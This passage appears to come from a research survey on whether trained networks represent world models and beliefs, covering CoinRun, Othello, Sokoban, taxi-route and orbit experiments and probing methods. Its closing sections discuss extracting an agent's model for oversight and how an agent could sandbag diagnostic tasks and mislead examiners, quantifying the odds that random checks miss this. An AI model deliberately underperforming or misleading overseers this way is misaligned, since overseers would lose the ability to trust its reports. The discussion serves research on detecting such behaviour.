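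Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels largely removed the shortcut. A regret bound of 0.02 could not have ruled it out, because an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would have had an average regret of at most 0.02. Training did not remove the shortcut in the dataset with seven bands, although exceptions to the simple rule were more common there, at 5 per cent. A likely reason is that heading for a visible coin is not much harder to learn than heading right, while seven alternating bands are much harder to learn than one threshold. The number of exceptions matters too. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained its agent on 100,000 levels, of which 2 per cent is 2,000.

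The variation need not cover every position where the coin might later appear. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. A maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

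CoinRun's levels already varied in other ways, because a program generated a new arrangement of obstacles for each one. No memorised sequence of jumps would have worked on all of them, and the trained agent could avoid obstacles in levels it had never seen. The agent learned a shortcut based on the coin's position, the one thing that never changed.

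## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers discovered the CoinRun agent's shortcut when they moved the coin. In other experiments, researchers have read variables directly from a network's activations, or altered the activations to see how the network's behaviour changed. A missing variable counts against the selection theorems only if the training tasks required it. These requirements differ between networks trained to predict and networks trained to act.

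### Training to predict and training to act

A network trained to predict receives part of a sequence, such as a text or a list of moves, and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, or *token*. As in classification, its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A network trained to act chooses actions and receives rewards. The theorems are about agents, but a predictor also does worse if it fails to distinguish histories that require different predictions.

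Prediction can require finer distinctions than action. When the catch was always worth 50 pounds, the mate lost nothing by confusing barometer readings that gave storm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.75 after both readings has an average loss 0.09 bits higher than one who distinguishes them. If the probabilities were 0.59 and 0.61, the difference would be only 0.0003 bits, so even a good predictor can merge very similar histories. But a network that predicts other people's recorded moves never has to learn the consequences of its own choices.

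### Beliefs about a hidden source

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained networks on data from sources whose hidden states they knew. One source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit is next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer can't tell whether the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1 is next. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the source's state differ, and so do the forecasts for the symbol after that.

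An agent that can use information about the past only through its memory must keep these two histories distinct in that memory. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence, so it could in principle work out the difference later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical argument is much less clear for transformers than for recurrent networks.

In their main test, Shai and colleagues used a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern. They calculated this pattern and looked for a linear readout of the network's 64-dimensional final activations that would reproduce it. The readout matched the pattern closely, even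 when they fitted it to only 20 per cent of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the readout mapped every sequence to the centre of the triangle.

In this source, different beliefs imply different forecasts for the next symbol, so learning to predict that symbol required distinguishing the beliefs. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations still matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-symbol forecasts, R² was only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols, although no single layer contained the whole pattern.

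These sources had at most five hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore produced the linear form even though performance on that task did not require it.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how transformers compute these beliefs. Exact updating goes through the symbols in order, because the effect of each one depends on the belief before it. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, handles all positions at once. It starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight for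 more distant ones. For one source, each step back multiplied the weight by 0.55, so a symbol five places further back counted about a twentieth as much. This produces a different fractal from that of the exact beliefs, and the rest of the layer converts it into something close to them. A probe for exact beliefs could therefore fail at an intermediate stage even though the network has them by the end.

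Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked how a network stores several hidden variables at once. They combined five independent sources into a single stream of tokens, with a vocabulary of 432 and nothing to mark the five parts. Representing the probability of every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing the probabilities for each source separately takes two dimensions per source, or ten in total. Either representation allows perfect prediction. Over training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell from about 100 to 11, and the representations of the five sources became nearly perpendicular. A network with 480 dimensions, which had room for the larger representation, also stored the sources separately.

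The researchers then replaced some of the tokens at random. This made the five beliefs depend on each other, so storing them separately reduced accuracy. The networks still started with about ten dimensions and added more later only if the noise was heavy. Training therefore favoured separate storage despite the loss of accuracy. This is evidence against the view that conventional training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, though the researchers had built the five-part structure into the data.

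### Beliefs in networks trained for reward

Earlier experiments looked for beliefs in networks trained by reinforcement learning. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would bring when part of the state was hidden. As training progressed, their memory carried more information about beliefs over the variables that mattered for choosing well, and less about beliefs over irrelevant ones. Networks whose memory carried more information about the relevant beliefs earned more reward.

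One would expect the increase from the aliasing theorem. The theorem does not imply the decrease, because it allows an agent to remember irrelevant details. These measurements show what the memory contained but not whether the agent used it. Better networks might also earn more reward and track beliefs more closely for separate reasons.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied how animals might predict reward from incomplete information. The usual theory is that animals first compute beliefs about the hidden state and then use those beliefs to estimate reward. Hennig and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate future reward, and it developed belief-like representations without a separate step for computing beliefs. They point out that computing beliefs explicitly is only one way to solve the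 problem, and not the one that scales best to complex environments.

A later paper, *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why simple memories can be enough. It proves that a linear memory can track beliefs exactly, in logarithmic form, when the hidden state changes deterministically. Suppose the boat stays in one of two bays, and each glimpse of the shore shows rock with probability 0.6 in bay A and 0.4 in bay B, and otherwise shows sand. Each glimpse of rock adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the log odds of bay A, and each glimpse of sand subtracts the same amount. A single unit that keeps a running total can hold the whole belief. The proof shows that such a memory is sufficient, but not that an agent must have one or that training will find it.

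*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares several ways of encoding the same beliefs for agents on eight tasks. The encodings that best preserved the beliefs were not always the best for choosing actions. Training an encoder in advance to extract the information a task requires could greatly improve performance, but it hurt performance when the encoder discarded uncertainty that the agent needed to decide what to investigate. For example, a crew that stores only its best guess about the bay cannot tell when it would be worth stopping to look again.

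### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs, and which moves are legal depends on where the discs already are. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The network was never shown the board, but a nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes did poorly. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed accordingly.

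In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues later reported finding a linear representation. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. A record of "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a linear probe for colour fails for the same reason as a linear probe for the tide in Code B, where a west wind reversed the meaning of the first unit. Using this distinction between own and opponent's discs, the researchers could control the network's predictions with simple additions to its activations.

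Whether a network uses the board it encodes can depend on how many layers it has. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time and encoded the board about as well as the first layers of larger networks did. Altering the encoded board showed that a four-layer network used it to choose moves but the one-layer network did not. The original interventions changed several layers at once, but according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), changing only one layer still had some effect.

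Some researchers doubt that this amounts to a world model. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues described an Othello network's computations as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules in place of one coherent model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite that analysis in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and reach a similar conclusion. They retrained Othello networks on small sets of examples in which each board position had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71. It was also worse at giving different answers for different positions, scoring 0.62 against the untrained network's 0.84. The positions it confused tended to have the same legal moves.

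These findings are compatible with the interventions. A network can compute the state of each square with a separate collection of rules and still base its predictions on the result, much as a lookup table can contain a world model in thousands of entries. To predict legal moves throughout a game, a network needs every detail of the board that could affect a later move, but it doesn't need the ability to learn an arbitrary new function of the board from a few examples, which is what the retraining tested. The results are evidence against a general-purpose model of Othello, but they don't show that the network lacked the information about the board.

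### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game from 250 million moves and had no separate component for predicting the next state. The agent had three recurrent layers and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move.

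The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the board alone. Together, the predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation.

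To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They altered the agent's activations to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to direct it towards the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random alterations of similar size. When they altered the planned route of a box instead, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. They renewed part of the alteration at every step, which might simply have blocked the short route. But in the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed.

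This is stronger evidence of planning than success alone, which led onlookers to credit Brooks's robot Herbert with plans it did not have. It also adds to the experiment by Richens and colleagues, whose agents had world models by design. A Sokoban agent needs information about the distant effects of each push, because whether a first push is good depends on the pushes that follow. But no theorem shows that an agent must store that information as a plan. The agent's design may have made planning easier to learn, since its activations are laid out in the same grid as the board and it can compute repeatedly before it moves. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

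### Taxi routes and a broken map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them. One network learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks.

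The turn that the networks ranked as most likely was almost always legal. Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why legality is a weak test. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A column is illegal only once it is full, so a player who ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. The *compression* test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. The *distinction* test checks whether it recognises continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The table gives the results for detours at one turn in ten. A perfect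 score on every test is 1.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A driver who always takes the shortest path never has to recover from a wrong turn. Training on such routes therefore did not require the knowledge needed for detours, so the first two networks' failures do not contradict the selection theorems. Random walks cover many more combinations of place and destination, and the network trained on them handled detours much better, but it still completed only 51 per cent of routes validly when detours replaced three-quarters of turns. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, many streets ran in impossible directions or would have needed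 flyovers.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations to move the taxi's apparent position to another intersection next to its destination. In a set of 200 cases, the network chose the right final turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used randomly chosen intersections. The network also had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations hard to reach.

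The illegal turns occurred because the network sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It stored more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their representations overlapped. When the signal for the true position was weak, interference from another intersection could make an illegal turn look legal. The signal was weakest late in a journey when the destination was still far away. Such cases made up 5.4 per cent of the states in one test but only 0.1 per cent of those in training.

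Strengthening the correct signal after each move raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore explains a good part of the failure, though this repair did not remove all of it. Someone who saw only the network's routes would have concluded that its map was wrong.

Intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, so confusing them often did no harm. The same kind of grouping could explain why retrained Othello networks confused positions with the same legal moves, even if the networks represented the whole board.

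The training data greatly affected the map. In a network of the same size trained on altered shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1 per cent of intersections with 90 per cent accuracy. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because there were 91 million random walks and only 31 million altered shortest paths. The network's shape and training objective also mattered. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped greatly on this task but widening them barely did. It also proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state. With this training, a probe could recover 94.8 per cent of street connections in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, up from 81.9 per cent.

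### Orbits without forces

In another experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. When they retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different, nonsensical law for each sample. In one of these laws, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.

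Predicting positions did not require knowing the forces, however. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can fit an ellipse to past positions can use it to predict later ones. Newton's formula for the force also includes the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a record of positions contains very little information about that mass.

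In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, which would have made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

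They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the forces. The network that saw 100 positions made smaller prediction errors over many steps, even though its representation of the forces was less accurate.

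The equation of motion explains the switch. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions must compute this last term, which depends on the planet's acceleration, the force divided by its mass. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, so with Δt = 0.2 the correction is 0.04. A network that sees 100 positions can use the curve of the orbit instead. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not alter the network's representation of the forces, so they did not establish that the network used it. But the probe results did change in a way that fits what each task required.

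### Varying the number of tasks

Researchers can test the effect of task demands more directly by training networks on different numbers of tasks about the same world. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) did this with the locations of 5,075 cities. Transformers were trained only on a code for each city and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. Networks trained on a single task were usually accurate, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks. But different tasks produced very different internal arrangements of the cities, from threads to fragmented clusters.

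Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common. Their similarity levelled off at about 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size. Most of the single-task networks were also accurate, so accuracy on one task did not require this shared form. Training on more than one task also helped with the question about crossing lines, which networks failed to learn alone but learned alongside any other task.

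The shared map was less flexible than it looked. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and retrained it on data that included 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic. When the network learned the new cities from questions about angles, it could use them in the other tasks too. When it learned them from distances, it could answer only distance questions about them.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained transformers on between 1 and 16 tasks about whole numbers and used linear probes to look for properties that none of the tasks had trained them to predict. The probes' average R² rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. For tasks about permutations, or orderings of a list, it rose from 0.207 to 0.301. An untrained network scored 0.215 on permutations, so training on a single task had not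 helped. A simpler type of network showed no such trend. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so those with more tasks saw fewer examples of each.

The choice of tasks could matter more than their number. Meng and colleagues gave the networks 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. A network trained on eight tasks, including finding the number after, scored 72 per cent. Trained without that related task, it scored 17 per cent. A network trained on all sixteen tasks scored 21 per cent, or 36 per cent with twice as much training.

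These networks learned to predict answers. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studied networks trained to act. It reports that varying the layout of the world, its objects or its connections made agents perform better from the start in a new set of tasks and made their initial estimates of future reward more accurate. Better representations could explain both improvements, but measurements of performance and prediction error do not show what the agents stored.

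### Large language models

Researchers usually have no list of hidden states to compare with a large language model's activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like patterns in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. The search produced 13 main candidates. A group of features can form a triangle by dividing up a range of contexts, without representing any uncertainty, so the researchers tested whether positions in the pattern improved predictions and whether altering them changed the model's output. One candidate had support from both tests. Such patterns may therefore exist in a language model, but the search could easily have missed others, and nobody knows which beliefs a model needs to predict ordinary text.

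The 2024 taxi study also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. A model can therefore solve fully specified puzzles without treating incomplete ones consistently. Models have improved greatly since then, and these scores measure the models' answers, not their activations.

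Developers now often train language models to predict text and then to act for reward, so both kinds of training affect what the resulting agents must represent. The search in Gemma and the seating puzzles did not test long sequences of actions or the effects of training for reward.

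## Using task demands to decide what to look for in a network

A researcher who probes a network has to choose which variables to look for. This was easy in the Othello and taxi experiments, because the researchers knew the rules of the game and the map of the streets. For a large language model, researchers usually have no such list of variables. The selection theorems can supply part of one, because they connect the tasks a network does well on with the distinctions it must keep.

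### From tasks to predictions about memory

The method has six steps:

1. Write down the task family, including how often each task occurs and what the network can observe when it chooses.
2. List pairs of situations that look the same at the moment of choice but call for different confident choices because of what happened earlier.
3. Measure the network's regret on the tasks that separate each pair.
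4. Where that regret is low, infer that the network stores something that distinguishes the two situations.
5. Probe for those distinctions and, for comparison, for some variables that no task requires.
6. Alter what the network has stored and check whether its choices change as predicted.

Nayebi's aliasing theorem is the basis for inferring from a network's low regret that it stores a distinction. The researcher has to find out by experiment how the network stores that distinction.

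### A maze with mirrored days

Suppose a recurrent network controls a simulated rat. Each day begins with a light on the left or the right, and on half of all days a tone marks the day as "mirrored". The rat then walks down a corridor with grey or green walls to a junction that always looks the same. The food is on the light's side with probability 0.9 on ordinary days and on the opposite side with probability 0.9 on mirrored days. The wall colour doesn't affect where the food is, and all combinations of light, tone and wall colour are equally common.

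| Light | Day | Better turn for food | Side of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Ordinary | Left | Left |
| Right | Ordinary | Right | Right |
| Left | Mirrored | Right | Left |
| Right | Mirrored | Left | Right |

If finding this food is the only task, a perfect network needs to store only the better turn. It can combine the light and the tone at the start of the day, record "left" or "right" in a single unit, and discard the rest. On days when that unit holds "left", the light was on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Probes for the light and the tone therefore each score 50 per cent. A more powerful probe would do no better, because the information is gone.

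The score of 50 per cent depends on how common mirrored days are. If only a tenth of days were mirrored, a probe for the light would score 90 per cent on the same memory, because the better turn would usually be on the light's side. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had stored the light. Fitting and testing the probe on equal numbers of ordinary and mirrored days avoids this mistake.

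Now suppose that a bell rings at the junction on a quarter of days, and that when it does, the food is on the light's side with probability 0.9 whether or not the day is mirrored. The best turns for any two rows of the table are then opposite either with the bell or without it. A network with low enough regret on both tasks must therefore separate all four cases.

A network that still stored only the better turn for ordinary food would have to guess which way to turn when the bell rang. It would succeed half the time instead of 90 per cent of the time, a regret of 0.44 on bell days and 0.11 overall. If the bell rang on only one day in fifty, the same failure would add just 0.009 to the overall regret, so an overall regret of 0.02 would not show whether the network remembered the light. A regret of 0.02 measured on bell days alone would show that it did, however rare those days were, because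 the network could then have confused at most 4.5 per cent of pairs with lights on opposite sides.

The network can separate the four cases in several ways, such as by storing the light and the type of day, or the light and the better turn. With the second code, mirroring is as hard to read as the tide was in Code B, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. Any of these codes may also store the wall colour, since doing so neither helps nor hurts.

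### What a probe result shows

The meaning of a probe's success or failure depends on what the tasks require and how well the network does them.

| | Probe succeeds | Probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks require the distinction and regret on them is low | The network stores it, as expected | The information is in another place or form |
| Tasks require the distinction and regret on them is high | The network has it but may use it badly | The network may lack it, or the probe may have missed it |
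| No task requires the distinction | The result needs another explanation | Nothing unexpected |

If a probe for the light fails even though the rat does well on bell days, the researcher should try other layers, other moments in the walk and nonlinear probes. The rat may also store the information outside the network's memory, for example by keeping to a different wall depending on the light. The aliasing theorem does not apply in that case.

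High regret makes a failed probe much less informative. In Bennett's experiments, part of the regret came from forgetting and part from poor use of what the network remembered. One way to separate the two is to freeze the network's memory and train a new output layer on bell days. If the rat's choices improve greatly, the memory already held information about the light. If they don't, that information may be missing, or the new layer may be unable to extract it.

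If a probe can decode wall colour from the network, the two food tasks don't explain why. A recurrent network may carry traces of its past inputs even with random weights, so the researcher should run the same probe on an untrained network. Colour may also have been correlated with the light in the training data. Or the developer may have trained the network to predict its next observation as well, which would make colour useful while the rat is still in the corridor. In a related result, Shai and colleagues found that their predictors kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols.

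Sometimes the researcher has overlooked a requirement. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. None of its rewards included speed, yet the researchers could recover accurate information from the agent about how the arm's speed changes. Speed determines where the tip goes next, so knowing about it helps the agent reach a position. A list of required variables therefore has to include whatever affects success, as well as the variables in the reward.

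### Intervention tests and the charge of circularity

A probe can show that the light is in memory, but the rat might ignore it. To test this, a researcher can change the stored light from left to right and leave the other unit alone. If the network stores the light and the type of day, the rat should turn the other way whether or not the bell rings. If it stores the light and the better turn, the rat's choice should change only when the bell rings. This experiment can therefore distinguish the two networks, which the theorem cannot do because both have zero regret. Changing a stored wall colour should not affect the rat's choices in either network.

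Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, based on the theorem of Richens and Everitt. In their view, requiring the agent to behave as if the world had changed amounts to assuming that it does well under interventions, and an agent that does well under enough interventions must have a causal model.

An experimenter who alters the stored light doesn't have to assume that the rat will respond correctly. It might turn the same way as before, or walk into a wall, so a correct response is still evidence. The warning does apply to a researcher who tries a hundred alterations and reports the one that produced the expected turn, which comes close to building in the result. It would be better to choose the alteration using days without the bell and then predict its effect on days with the bell. Even then, success would show only that the network uses a record of the light.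 A network that looked up a fixed turn for each case would pass too, without predicting anything about the food.

### Questioning an agent or reading its activations

The behavioural methods need less access than probes, since an observer only has to set the agent's goals and see its first actions. Richens and colleagues' procedure also works unchanged on any agent that meets the theorem's conditions, while a probe may need refitting whenever the network changes.

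This method takes many questions. With goals of 100 attempts, raising the threshold one step at a time can take 100 questions per transition, or 200,000 for the environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search, which halves the range with each question, is much faster. It needs about seven questions per transition, or 14,000 in total. In a maze with 625 states and 5 actions, even the binary search would take nearly 14 million questions, unless the observer already knew which moves were possible.

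Agents that choose at random require more questions. If the observer asks the question once at each of the 101 thresholds and counts the answers, Nayebi's estimate of the transition probability has a standard error of up to 0.05. Asking 25 times at each threshold reduces this to 0.01, but takes about 5 million questions for the small environment. Richens and Everitt's proof of their causal theorem assumes unlimited exact access to the policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how many sampled choices would be enough.

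Letcher and colleagues use a kind of access between behaviour and activations. Many agents learn *action values*, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, with later rewards usually counting for less. An action's value should equal the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a crew puts the value of arriving in harbour at 10, of being swept back to sea at 4, and of steering north at 8.8. Then

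10p + 4(1 − p) = 8.8,

so the crew's values imply a probability p of 0.8 for reaching harbour.

One goal is enough here because there are only two outcomes. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment where an action might lead to any state, as many goals as states are almost always enough, if the values are exact. If every action has a fixed result, one goal usually suffices. These can be ordinary goals, such as reaching a particular state, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at long sequences of bets.

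Their experimental results exceeded what the theorems guarantee. The arm's action values had a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal for three new goals, including one about speed. The researchers also trained one agent to drive a car to certain positions on a hill and another to reach certain speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, measured by squared error. The agents may have learned the same mistakes, or the fitting procedure may have introduced them. The method does not cover hidden states or agents without action values, and Letcher and colleagues did not test it on very large finite environments.

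Probes are more informative than behaviour when an agent doesn't act on what it knows, such as a rat that remembers the light but turns the wrong way. Behaviour can also be ambiguous when the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. If the rat turns away from the light on an ordinary day, it may want the food and have mistaken the day for a mirrored one, or it may be avoiding the food. As Levine notes, behaviour alone cannot identify both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

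All these methods depend on a choice of variables. A probe needs examples labelled with the light or the tone. Richens and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised because its only input is the policy, but someone must still write the goals in terms of particular states and actions. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but a researcher must then work out what those features represent. Levine asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other. Wentworth and Lorell have found conditions that guarantee this, but a network may not satisfy them.

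### Extracting a model to check an agent's plans

Several AI safety proposals require an accurate model of the agent's surroundings to predict a plan's effects before the agent carries it out. Supervisors may be unable to build such a model when the agent knows more than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it from the agent, since the extracted model's guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long goals. New methods of oversight are needed because, according to Levine, current safety practice relies on reading the text in which models reason, and new models can increasingly reason without it.

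The proof assumes a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment, and an agent that does well on all the required goals. The environment of an agent that browses the web or writes software does not meet these conditions, and nobody could list all of that environment's states. Nayebi's lottery questions are a more promising starting point, because they recover one prediction at a time and allow hidden states. A supervisor could ask only about the predictions a plan depends on. For a plan with 20 uncertain steps and ten lottery tickets for each, that would take 200 questions, or more if the agent's choices are random.

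AI systems could do some of the questioning. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models observed and tested other agents' behaviour, then tried to reconstruct their policies as working programs. The models recovered a substantial part of the policies but fell far short of complete success. Running their own tests helped only when they could design informative ones and use the results.

Rare disasters are especially hard to check because the theorem's bound is weak for small probabilities. If each step of a plan has a 0.001 chance of wrecking the boat, the chance of a wreck over 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.0001 in the estimated chance per step only if the agent maintains that rate on goals more than 200,000 steps deep.

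A plan may also involve actions that nobody has tested. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that a learned world model can be exact on everything that happens in deployment while the effects of untried actions remain uncertain. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) adds that optimising a policy can lead it into situations outside the model's data. It suggests precautions such as restricting plans to familiar actions and planning for the worst case where the model is uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) similarly derives limits on how well past behaviour can predict an agent in a new environment, even if a world model guides its choices.

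Lu and colleagues show a more modest use, which they call a scoped audit. They certified the parts of a 625-state maze where the transition probabilities implied by an agent's choices were accurate. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed both in certified parts, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper in uncertified parts. This is encouraging, but the certification used the maze's true probabilities, which a supervisor would not have in the cases that motivate the proposal.

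The most serious difficulty is that an agent might not try its best on the diagnostic tasks. Suppose a crew knows that steering north reaches harbour with probability 0.8 but bets as if it were 0.9. In the goals with ten attempts, they switch at nine successes instead of eight and make only one wrong bet. Their regret is 0.40 on that bet and 0.036 on average, so an examiner might well pass them. Their bets are also consistent with a belief of 0.9. Deliberate failure is therefore a third possible reason for poor choices, besides a false belief and bad planning, and behaviour alone may not show which reason applies. *RevengeBench* leaves the study of agents that conceal their behaviour to future work.

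An examiner who knows the true probability of a transition can detect when an agent misleads them about it, but then doesn't need the agent's model for that transition. Checking a random sample gives some protection. If the agent misleads the examiner about 20 of 2,000 transitions, a random check of 100 will miss all of them with probability 0.36. If it misleads the examiner about only one, the check will miss it with probability 0.95. The most dangerous transitions may also be impossible to test safely.

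Ordinary work also provides evidence, because acting on a false belief there leads to worse results. Suppose the same crew hails a pilot with a success rate of 0.85 whenever one is available. If they want to reach harbour, this implies that they think steering north themselves is less likely to succeed, which contradicts their bets. To keep up the pretence, they would have to turn the pilot away and accept a regret of 0.06. A supervisor with access to the network could also compare its activations during bets and real voyages. If a probe reads 0.8 in both settings, and an intervention changes the crew's choice about the pilot but not their bets, that would suggest that they know the true figure and are not using it when they bet.
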